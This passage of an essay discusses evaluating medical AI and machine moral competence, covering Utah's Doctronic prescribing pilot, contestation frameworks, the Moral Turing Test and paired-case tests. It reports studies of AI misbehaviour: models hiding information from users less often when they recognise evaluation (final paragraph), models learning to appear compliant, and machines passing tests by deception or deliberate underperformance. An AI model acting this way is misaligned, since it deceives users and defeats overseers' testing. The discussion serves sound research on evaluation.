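Under the agreement, anyone the software injures can still seek legal remedies from Doctronic, and the company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But the state promises not to take licensing action against a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. The legal scholar Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, as TechTarget reports in *Physicians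 mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In a later presentation, *Healthcare AI*, Utah officials told the medical board that the pilot's terms now make liability clearer. Because the company remains open to claims, this is not a full responsibility gap, but the prescriber named on a renewal may have had no part in the decision.

### What the agreement figures measure

In the first five months, Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When they wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. The doctors thought 69% of the cases that Doctronic passed on needed a doctor and that passing on the other 31% was too cautious.

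These figures are encouraging, but they don't directly show what matters most, which is how many of the patients who needed a doctor's attention the software identified. That number can be roughly estimated, but it depends on whose judgement counts. In 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals and pass on 280 cases. The first doctor would question about 65 of the renewals and think about 193 of the 280 cases really needed a doctor. By that doctor's standard, 258 patients needed attention and the software identified 193 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. If one doctor's acceptance is enough to make a renewal appropriate, only about 22 of the 720 were doubtful, and the same software has a sensitivity of 90%.

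As Fierce Healthcare notes, the sample was also small and the figures came from doctors working for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. These doctors judged the renewals from information the software had gathered. If the software never asked a patient about her dizziness, a doctor reading its notes might agree with the renewal for the same bad reason.

An earlier figure is even less informative. Doctronic told the state that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 cases. The diagnoses matched in only 81%. The cases were urgent care, not renewals, and the company's two founders co-wrote the study.

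The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a problem similar to the one Obermeyer and colleagues found. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Doctronic's target is whether a renewal is appropriate. A drug can be safe to renew even when a better one exists, and the software has no authority to suggest the change. It could therefore be right about every renewal and still leave a patient worse off than if she had talked to her doctor once a year. But some patients in rural Utah have no doctor nearby and may otherwise run out of medicine.

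The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, noting that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that disagreements between doctors and the software carried at most a minor to moderate risk. It also says the state does not yet have robust evidence of benefits and will measure the effects on particular groups of patients later. Until it does, nobody can say whether the 91% figure hides a group like the one in the worked example.

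Review in the third phase will be much less likely to catch rare mistakes. Suppose Doctronic approves 1,000 renewals a month and five of them are dangerous. A random check of 5% would miss all five about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a check of 10% would miss all five about 59% of the time. Pharmacists will also be able to question renewals, and other software will look for warning signs, but a low number of reported errors would still be weaker evidence that few errors occurred than it is in the first phase.

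The choice of overseers also reflects a view about who can recognise a fault. The programme's five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists and no doctors, as Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state has since formed a joint working group with the licensing board. A newer pilot goes beyond renewals by letting an app made by Nolla Health choose a first acne prescription from eight creams and gels. It has done so since October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it.

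### Wrongs that accuracy does not measure

Some faults would remain even if a device served every group equally well and had the right target. Suppose a patient on the bedside blood-pressure device is awake and wants the drug stopped because it is making her fingers numb. She understands that her pressure may fall. The hospital rates the device by how much of the time it keeps patients' pressure in the target range. The hospital would wrong her by continuing the infusion against her will, but the device would get a better rating than if a nurse respected her refusal and let her pressure drop.

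The hospital should probably also count overridden refusals. But the count would only show how often the device overrode a refusal, and some refusals should not be decisive. The summary of Johan Hoorn's chapter in *Machine Medical Ethics*, edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015), raises the question of whether a robot caring for someone with advanced dementia should obey every command. To judge whether overriding a refusal was wrong, someone has to look at what the patient understood and what was at stake.

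A device can also wrong people by giving them no explanation. Two patients may receive the same correct referral, one from a doctor who points to the bleeding in the photograph and the other from software that only prints a result. Sensitivity is the same in both cases. Many people would still choose the software if it were more accurate, and doctors can't always explain their hunches. But an explanation lets a patient notice mistakes, such as a wrong dose in her record, and helps her decide what to do next.

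Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The company must also log each of the software's decision points. But the agreement waives telehealth providers' usual duty to make medical records available to patients. A patient whose prescription renewal the software refuses could therefore get a second opinion without learning why it refused. The state has since tightened its record-keeping requirements.

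In the same collection, Mark Coeckelbergh argues that good healthcare depends on how carers engage with patients, which takes skill and attention. This is another reason to consider more than whether a device's decisions are correct. A hospital might adopt an accurate device and find that nurses visit patients less often because the readings look fine. The patients may have lost something valuable, even though all the device's decisions were correct.

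### Contesting a machine's decision

If performance figures can miss all these faults, people need some other way to raise them. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes a framework that allows a third party to challenge a machine's moral decisions. Developers can also use it to examine their own products. It has five grounds:

- **Ethical:** The decision had bad consequences, broke a duty or violated someone's rights, or went against an ethical principle.
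- **Epistemological:** The machine had false, missing or irrelevant information, or learned from biased or unrepresentative data.
- **Explainable:** The machine can't give an adequate explanation.
- **Empirical:** The machine had the right information but still produced an unintended result, or none.
- **Evaluative:** People can't give the machine feedback, intervene or override it.

The challenger also identifies the stage of the product's life, from concept to redesign, and says whether the effects are individual, local, societal or global. Aijaz writes the result as P ∩ E ∩ S ⇒ C, where P is the stage, E the grounds, S the spheres of influence and C the challenge. The symbol ∩ normally means the items that sets have in common, but stages and grounds have no items in common, so the formula makes more sense as "combine these three". The challenger scores each part, but Aijaz sets no fixed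 standard for scoring.

The grounds cover most of the faults in this section. The patient whose refusal the device ignored has an ethical complaint, and also an evaluative one if nobody could intervene. The worse-served group in the screening example could point to unrepresentative data. The cost algorithm is harder to place because it had accurate data and did what its makers intended. The best ground there is probably ethical, because the result was unfair.

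Nobody appears to have tried the framework on a real system. Aijaz illustrates it with three imagined cases: a robot vacuum cleaner that injures a pet turtle, a medical system that allocates vaccines and donor organs, and a military drone that mistakes a selfie stick for a weapon. Aijaz acknowledges several limitations. People usually challenge a machine only after it is in use, and it may make millions of decisions about individuals before a complaint gets attention. In healthcare, there may be no time for a challenge before the decision takes effect. The legal routes for challenging a decision are also often unclear.

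Aijaz's framework is also too narrow, because it covers only artificial moral agents, meaning machines whose makers say they make moral decisions. IDx-DR is described only as detecting retinopathy, Doctronic as renewing routine prescriptions, and the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied as predicting cost. The framework would therefore exclude all three, although each makes decisions that can wrong people. It would be better to let people challenge any machine whose decisions affect them, whether or not its makers call those decisions moral. General frameworks for contesting AI systems already exist, and the five grounds could supplement them.

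Patients can also use a right to challenge only if they know that something is wrong. A patient whom the software needlessly refers to an eye specialist will soon find out, but one whom it wrongly clears will have no reason to complain until her sight gets worse. A Black patient whom the cost algorithm passed over could not have known that a white patient with the same score was healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this only because they had the algorithm's scores together with the health records of nearly 50,000 people. Regulators and independent researchers are likely to be the most useful challengers of such faults, if hospitals and manufacturers give them the data.

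## Whether tests of behaviour can show moral competence

A machine that uses language seems easier to check than the cost algorithm, because people can ask it moral questions and judge its answers. Philosophers proposed a test of this kind long before any machine was likely to pass it.

### The Moral Turing Test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described the Moral Turing Test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality. The interrogator might ask both players whether a nurse may lie to a dying man who wants to know if his daughter survived a crash, and question them about their answers. By this criterion, the machine is a moral agent if interrogators can't identify it more often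 than they would by guessing.

Stahl explains that the test is meant to get round disagreements about ethics. Philosophers don't agree on what makes an action right, so they are unlikely to agree on what a machine would need to act rightly. The test lets each interrogator apply her own standards. It also avoids the question of whether the machine is conscious.

One flaw is that a short test is easier to pass than a long one, because the machine passes when interrogators fail to find a difference between it and a person. Suppose an interrogator can tell the two apart 60% of the time. Over ten conversations, she would have to be right at least nine times before the organisers could be 95% confident that she wasn't guessing. She has only about a 5% chance of doing that well, so the machine would almost always pass. Over 200 conversations, it would fail more than four times out of five.

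Stahl's more basic objection is that the test can show at most that a machine convinces people it can reason about morality, which reveals little about whether it acts morally. People, too, can speak well about honesty and still cheat on their taxes. Stahl also doubts that every decent person would pass, because some argue badly and interrogators disagree about what is moral. More recent evidence supports his main point. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) note in *Beyond Verdicts* that how well a language model understands moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them.

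Allen and colleagues considered a version of the test based on conduct. Judges would read descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, with no clues to which was which, and try to identify the machine. But judges might recognise the machine because it consistently behaved better, so Allen and colleagues suggested a comparative test. In this test, judges say which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes unless they choose it significantly more often than the person. This removes the penalty for good behaviour, but the standard is still only as high as the person in the comparison. A machine could also pass if it behaved slightly better than people in most cases but appallingly in a few.

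Stahl expected computers to fail the Moral Turing Test because they don't grasp meaning, but he conceded that a computer that passed the ordinary Turing Test would probably pass the moral one too. Brophy (2025) mentions in *Black Box Deployed* that researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that the language model GPT-4.5 passed a version of the ordinary test. If Stahl's concession was right, current models can probably pass a Moral Turing Test. He would then have to say either that they grasp meaning or that a machine can pass without grasping it. The second answer fits the rest of his argument better, but it means the test can't settle the question he cared about. He seems to have anticipated this, since he wrote that even a pass would require another debate about what it meant.

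Beavers (2011) objects to what the test implies about morality. If a machine can be a moral agent just by producing the right behaviour, then moral agency no longer requires conscience or intention, and he thinks this leads to a kind of ethical nihilism. This is a good objection to defining moral agency by the test, but it has less force if a pass is only one piece of evidence about a machine. Of the four views of moral status, Coeckelbergh's is the most favourable to the test, because he thinks people are justified in judging a machine by how it appears. But even he would want the machine to appear free and morally sensitive in what it does as well as in what it writes.

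### Verifying the design instead

Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016) that imitation is the wrong basis for evaluating a machine. A machine can pass the test by deceiving people, for instance by describing a childhood it never had, or despite poor reasoning if its conversation is convincing enough. It can also pass while behaving worse than it is able to, because it only has to resemble a person.

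One proposal is verification, in which designers would build a machine that makes decisions by reasoning from explicitly represented norms. People could inspect this reasoning to establish how the machine will behave before using it. Baum and colleagues' grid agent comes close to this, because an inspector can work out what it will do from its ranked rules, without watching it perform a rescue.

Verification has an advantage over conversation when a mistake could kill someone. But it suits machines with explicit rules, and a language model has no list of norms to inspect. Brophy thinks full transparency is not feasible for such models. He also doubts that a rule-based system could supervise one, since the model might learn to appear compliant or get around the rules.

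Inspectors can verify part of a machine, though. The engineers who built Ruth's care robot, which told her son she had refused her heart medicine, could have put a simple program between its language model and its telephone to block calls to anyone not on a list Ruth had approved. An inspector could check this program thoroughly enough to establish that the robot could not ring her son unless he was on the list, whatever the model wrote. This would not show that the model understood why privacy matters, or that it would make good decisions about people on the list. People still need some way to test the model on those decisions.

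### When judges prefer the machine

Aharoni and colleagues (2024) tried a version of the test in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*. They gave a representative sample of 299 US adults pairs of short moral evaluations, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The participants, who didn't know where the evaluations came from, rated GPT-4's more highly on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then asked them which evaluations came from a computer, and they answered correctly significantly more often than chance.

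GPT-4 therefore did well on the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because its reasoning seemed better than a person's, although other explanations are possible, such as differences in style.

If the machine's answer is better in eight out of ten pairs, a judge who always guesses that the better answer is the machine's will be right 80% of the time. To lower the judge's accuracy to 50%, the machine would have to give the worse answer in half of the pairs. A developer who wanted the machine to pass would have to make it argue less well, which is the kind of result Arnold and Scheutz warned about.

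Other researchers have since found similar preferences. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, published between 2020 and 2025, and found seven that used some form of Moral Turing Test. In several of these, judges rated the models at least as highly as people, particularly when the models were recent. In one of them, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess the quality of the reasoning directly. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that many ordinary people even prefer an AI's reasoning to that of "The Ethicist", an advice column in *The New York Times*.

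These studies show that people find the models' moral writing convincing. This finding matters, partly because people may follow convincing advice without checking it, but it is weak evidence of moral competence. The judges in Kilov and colleagues' experiments, for instance, rated professional philosophers no more highly than members of the public. Aharoni and colleagues' participants also read finished passages, whereas Turing's interrogator could ask further questions and look for confusion behind a fluent first answer. The blind comparison in DARPA's In the Moment programme likewise measures what people find acceptable.

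### What the *Nature* paper asks for

Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, May among them, responded to such findings in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. Their paper relies on the distinction between moral performance and moral competence, which May sums up as "You can perform well but not understand". A hospital that wants a model to help allocate donor organs, for example, can test it on only a small fraction of the cases it will handle. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that the model will perform reliably on the rest.

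One of several obstacles to testing for moral competence is the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. For example, if a model is asked whether it is right to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five, its training data probably includes the question, the usual answers and decades of commentary on them.

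Haas and colleagues propose writing questions that no model has seen and that are designed to expose guesswork. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Presumably the family relationships sound enough like incest that a model relying on familiar patterns might condemn them. They also want examiners to put the same question in different words and formats, because a model's answer can change with either. In one study they cite, models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

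Another obstacle is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and a small change in the situation can alter which of them matter. May gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore want examiners to vary many details in each question, both morally relevant and irrelevant, and see which ones affect the answer.

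The remaining obstacle is pluralism. According to UAB Reporter, moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so there may be no single set of right answers. Haas and colleagues say that the world may eventually need an international effort to develop culturally specific tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a different problem, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. Examiners can deal with the first problem partly by consulting people in more places. For the second, they would have to find out whether a model gives one user a Kantian answer and another a utilitarian answer merely because they worded the question differently.

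### One case with two changes

Ruth's robot can illustrate how an examiner might vary the details. Suppose the original case is this:

*On Tuesday evening Ruth, who is eighty and lives alone, refuses her heart medicine because it makes her dizzy. She understands the risk. Should her care robot ring her son to tell him?*

In one altered version, Ruth asked the robot a month ago to ring her son whenever she missed a dose. This is morally relevant because the call would then be something she wanted rather than a breach of confidence. Another version differs from the original only in that it happens on Thursday.

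Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the examiner should ask each version many times. Suppose a model recommends the call in 10 of 100 replies to the original case, in 90 when Ruth has asked for it, and in 12 when it is Thursday. Her request has made a difference of 80 percentage points and the day a difference of 2, which could easily be chance. This is the pattern one would hope for. Others would be less reassuring:

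| Does Ruth's request change the answer? | Does the day change the answer? | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model responds to what she wanted |
| No | No | The model follows a fixed rule, such as never contacting relatives |
| Yes | Yes | The model reacts to almost any change in the text |
| No | Yes | The model relies on an accident of wording |

If the robot should respect Ruth's confidence unless she has asked it to call, a model that never recommends calling gets two of the three versions right. An examiner who counted correct verdicts would give it 67%, which might look respectable, and would miss that its answers did not depend on Ruth's wishes at all.

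A single case is only weak evidence, even if it produces the best pattern in the table. The model might react to the words "asked the robot to ring" without considering what Ruth wanted. The examiner could check this by saying that Ruth had asked the robot to ring her son about his birthday, which uses nearly the same words but gives no permission to discuss her medicine. The examiner could also word the real permission differently, as in "If I ever skip these, get him on the phone." A model that relied on keywords would probably get at least one of these wrong. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by a research group at the Australian National University, describes a similar problem in a 2022 study by Jin and colleagues of when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. The models in the study relied heavily on literal rules and word associations, and missed what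 the rules were for.

The examiner also has to be right about which details are irrelevant. If a nurse visits every Wednesday morning, a refusal on Tuesday is less dangerous than one on Thursday, and a good model should take the day into account. People from different cultures may also disagree about which details matter. Some might think it important that Ruth's son is her eldest child, while others would consider this irrelevant. Comparing versions of a case reduces the need for people to agree on the verdict, but they still have to agree on what should affect it.

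Another language model could mark the answers quickly, but it would need the ability that the test is meant to measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a bootstrapping problem. It proposes checking whether a model picks out the same moral features in a story when morally irrelevant details change, so that nobody has to decide whether each answer is correct. The stories would cover different kinds of moral concern and social settings. But a model that answered "honesty" to every question would pass this check, so the method also needs cases where the answer should change.

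### How much paired cases can show

No study has used the three versions of Ruth's case, but several have tested consistency in other ways, and MINT Lab summarises their results. Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. The best models gave consistent answers only 60% to 80% of the time when the wording changed. Nunes and colleagues (2024) compared the general values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgements about particular cases. The general values accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in those judgements. For people the figure was 17% to 38%, which is higher but still low. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better.

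Results like these count against moral competence, since someone who responds to relevant considerations should not change her mind when only the wording changes. Good results are harder to interpret. If a model responded correctly to hundreds of unfamiliar pairs of cases, it would be difficult to explain its answers as memorised text. Something in the model would have to distinguish Ruth's permission from her request about the birthday, and draw similar distinctions in many other kinds of case. The model would then be answering because of what matters morally, in the same modest sense in which the grid agent waits *because* someone is on the bridge. Behavioural tests can provide good evidence of this kind of competence if the cases are varied enough.

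Tests of behaviour can't provide evidence of everything philosophers have meant by moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* observes that if competence includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. Véliz's zombies would give perfect answers to every pair of cases, so no such test could persuade her that a machine cared about Ruth. May himself doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, although he thinks future ones might be.

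Even in the modest sense, the tests may leave out part of what competence involves. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on which values models have and neglected whether models can work out what those values require in practice. A robot might give Ruth's privacy the right weight every time and refuse to ring her son, but then leave a message about her medicine where her neighbour could hear it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) suggests measuring whether an agent's values have the structure that competence requires before deciding what those values ought to be, and without using human answers as the standard. That would avoid some disputes about whose answers are right, but an agent with well-organised bad values might still score well.

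### How much competence is enough?

*Beyond Verdicts* and *Black Box Deployed* give different answers to what a machine must show before people rely on it. Snoswell and colleagues reject the idea that most moral questions have one correct answer against which to mark a model. They take from the political philosopher John Rawls the idea that reasonable people can disagree, and they want models to meet the standard that people in a diverse society expect of one another. On their account, a reasonable agent has four features:

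- Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range.
- It can justify them with adequate reasons.
- It is consistent across morally similar situations.
- Its mistakes are reasonable ones.

Existing tests cover little of this. All but one of the 69 papers in the survey judged models on their verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, such as the opinion of a crowd or an expert. In 33 papers the researchers asked for justifications, and in 27 they assessed the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether the justification had actually produced the verdict. (The survey is less clear about the first feature. It counts ten papers that assessed whether verdicts were within acceptable bounds, but later describes this as untouched.)

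Snoswell and colleagues, like Kilov and colleagues, object that nearly all the papers used cases that already highlight what matters morally. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. Their one possible exception is *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), in which Hendrycks and colleagues had software agents play text adventure games and recorded their immoral actions. According to MINT Lab, agents steered by a language model's moral knowledge behaved immorally 39% less, without doing worse at the games. This comes much closer to answering Stahl's complaint about talk and conduct, although behaving well in a game does not show that an agent would behave well in a hospital.

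Snoswell and colleagues want future tests to use the unfiltered information that working agents receive and produce. An examiner would give the robot a full day of Ruth's conversation, most of it about the weather and her grandchildren, instead of asking it directly whether to ring her son. The examiner would then check whether the robot noticed that the refusal raised a moral question, and whether it realised what else it needed to know, such as whether Ruth had said whom it could tell. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether models could recognise that they needed more information.

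Brophy asks for less. He assumes that language models are not moral agents and have no real moral understanding, and he thinks they don't need either before people use them. His question is whether a system reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do, accepts correction and gives people satisfactory explanations. He proposes ten criteria. A system should:

- act in line with widely accepted moral norms
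- respond to context
- keep to a coherent set of values
- acknowledge reasonable disagreement
- withstand manipulation
- be trustworthy
- accept correction
- give some insight into its decisions
- manage complex tasks without constant supervision
- show moral imagination, including the ability to criticise unjust norms

He admits that some of these are hard to measure and calls them partly aspirational. Moral imagination in particular seems a lot to ask of a system that needs no understanding.

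Brophy considers the objection, which he calls "moral fakery", that a system meeting his criteria only imitates morality, like an actor playing a virtuous man. He accepts the comparison but says that an actor who always did what a virtuous man would do would be good enough. This is convincing for many purposes. In Brophy's example of a driverless bus, passengers mainly need the bus to stop for people crossing the road, and would gain little from knowing that it cared about them.

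The two standards are closer than this suggests. Both accept a range of verdicts, and both require a machine to respond to relevant features of a situation. Suppose a bus waits for a slow passenger in every trial because it recognises white sticks. It might drive off without a blind woman who has a guide dog. Brophy doesn't care whether the bus understands blindness, but he wants it to behave reliably in new situations, so he has good reason to use paired cases to find out what it responds to.

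They disagree more about explanations. Snoswell and colleagues want a justification to be true, so it must give the considerations that actually led to the verdict and would lead to similar verdicts elsewhere. Brophy accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", a well-reasoned justification that the system produces after the decision and that may not describe how it decided. He points out that people do this too, since psychologists have found that much human moral reasoning comes after an intuitive judgement.

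There is evidence that models' explanations change in this way. Samway and colleagues (2025), whose work MINT Lab describes, tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. The later explanations therefore can't simply have been reports of the earlier reasoning, and that reasoning may not have caused the answer either.

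Brophy thinks sound confabulation is still useful because it helps people to understand a system and correct its faults. The first claim seems right, since a good argument can help someone decide whether to accept a verdict, wherever the argument came from. But it is doubtful that confabulation helps people correct faults. Suppose Ruth's robot says it rang her son because her safety outweighed her privacy, when in fact it rings relatives whenever a conversation contains the word "refuse". Its engineers might teach it to give privacy more weight, and it would still ring him the next time she used the word. People invent reasons too, which is why an inquiry into a patient's death doesn't rely only on the surgeon's account.

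The right standard probably depends on what the machine is for. If a chatbot offers arguments to a person who will weigh them and decide for herself, the quality of the arguments matters most. If a machine acts alone, whoever investigates its mistakes needs to know what caused them, so Snoswell and colleagues' stricter standard seems right. Neither standard requires a machine that could be blamed. Brophy expects responsibility to lie with designers, companies and regulators, and Snoswell and colleagues say any guilt or blame for a model's failures belongs to its user or developer.

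Both standards also depend on a machine behaving the same way in ordinary use as it does in tests, which isn't guaranteed. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that language models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from their users, when they recognised they were being evaluated. A hospital that tested Ruth's robot only with obvious exam questions might therefore overestimate how well it behaves. The hospital would learn more from the robot's records of ordinary evenings, if Ruth agreed to share them.
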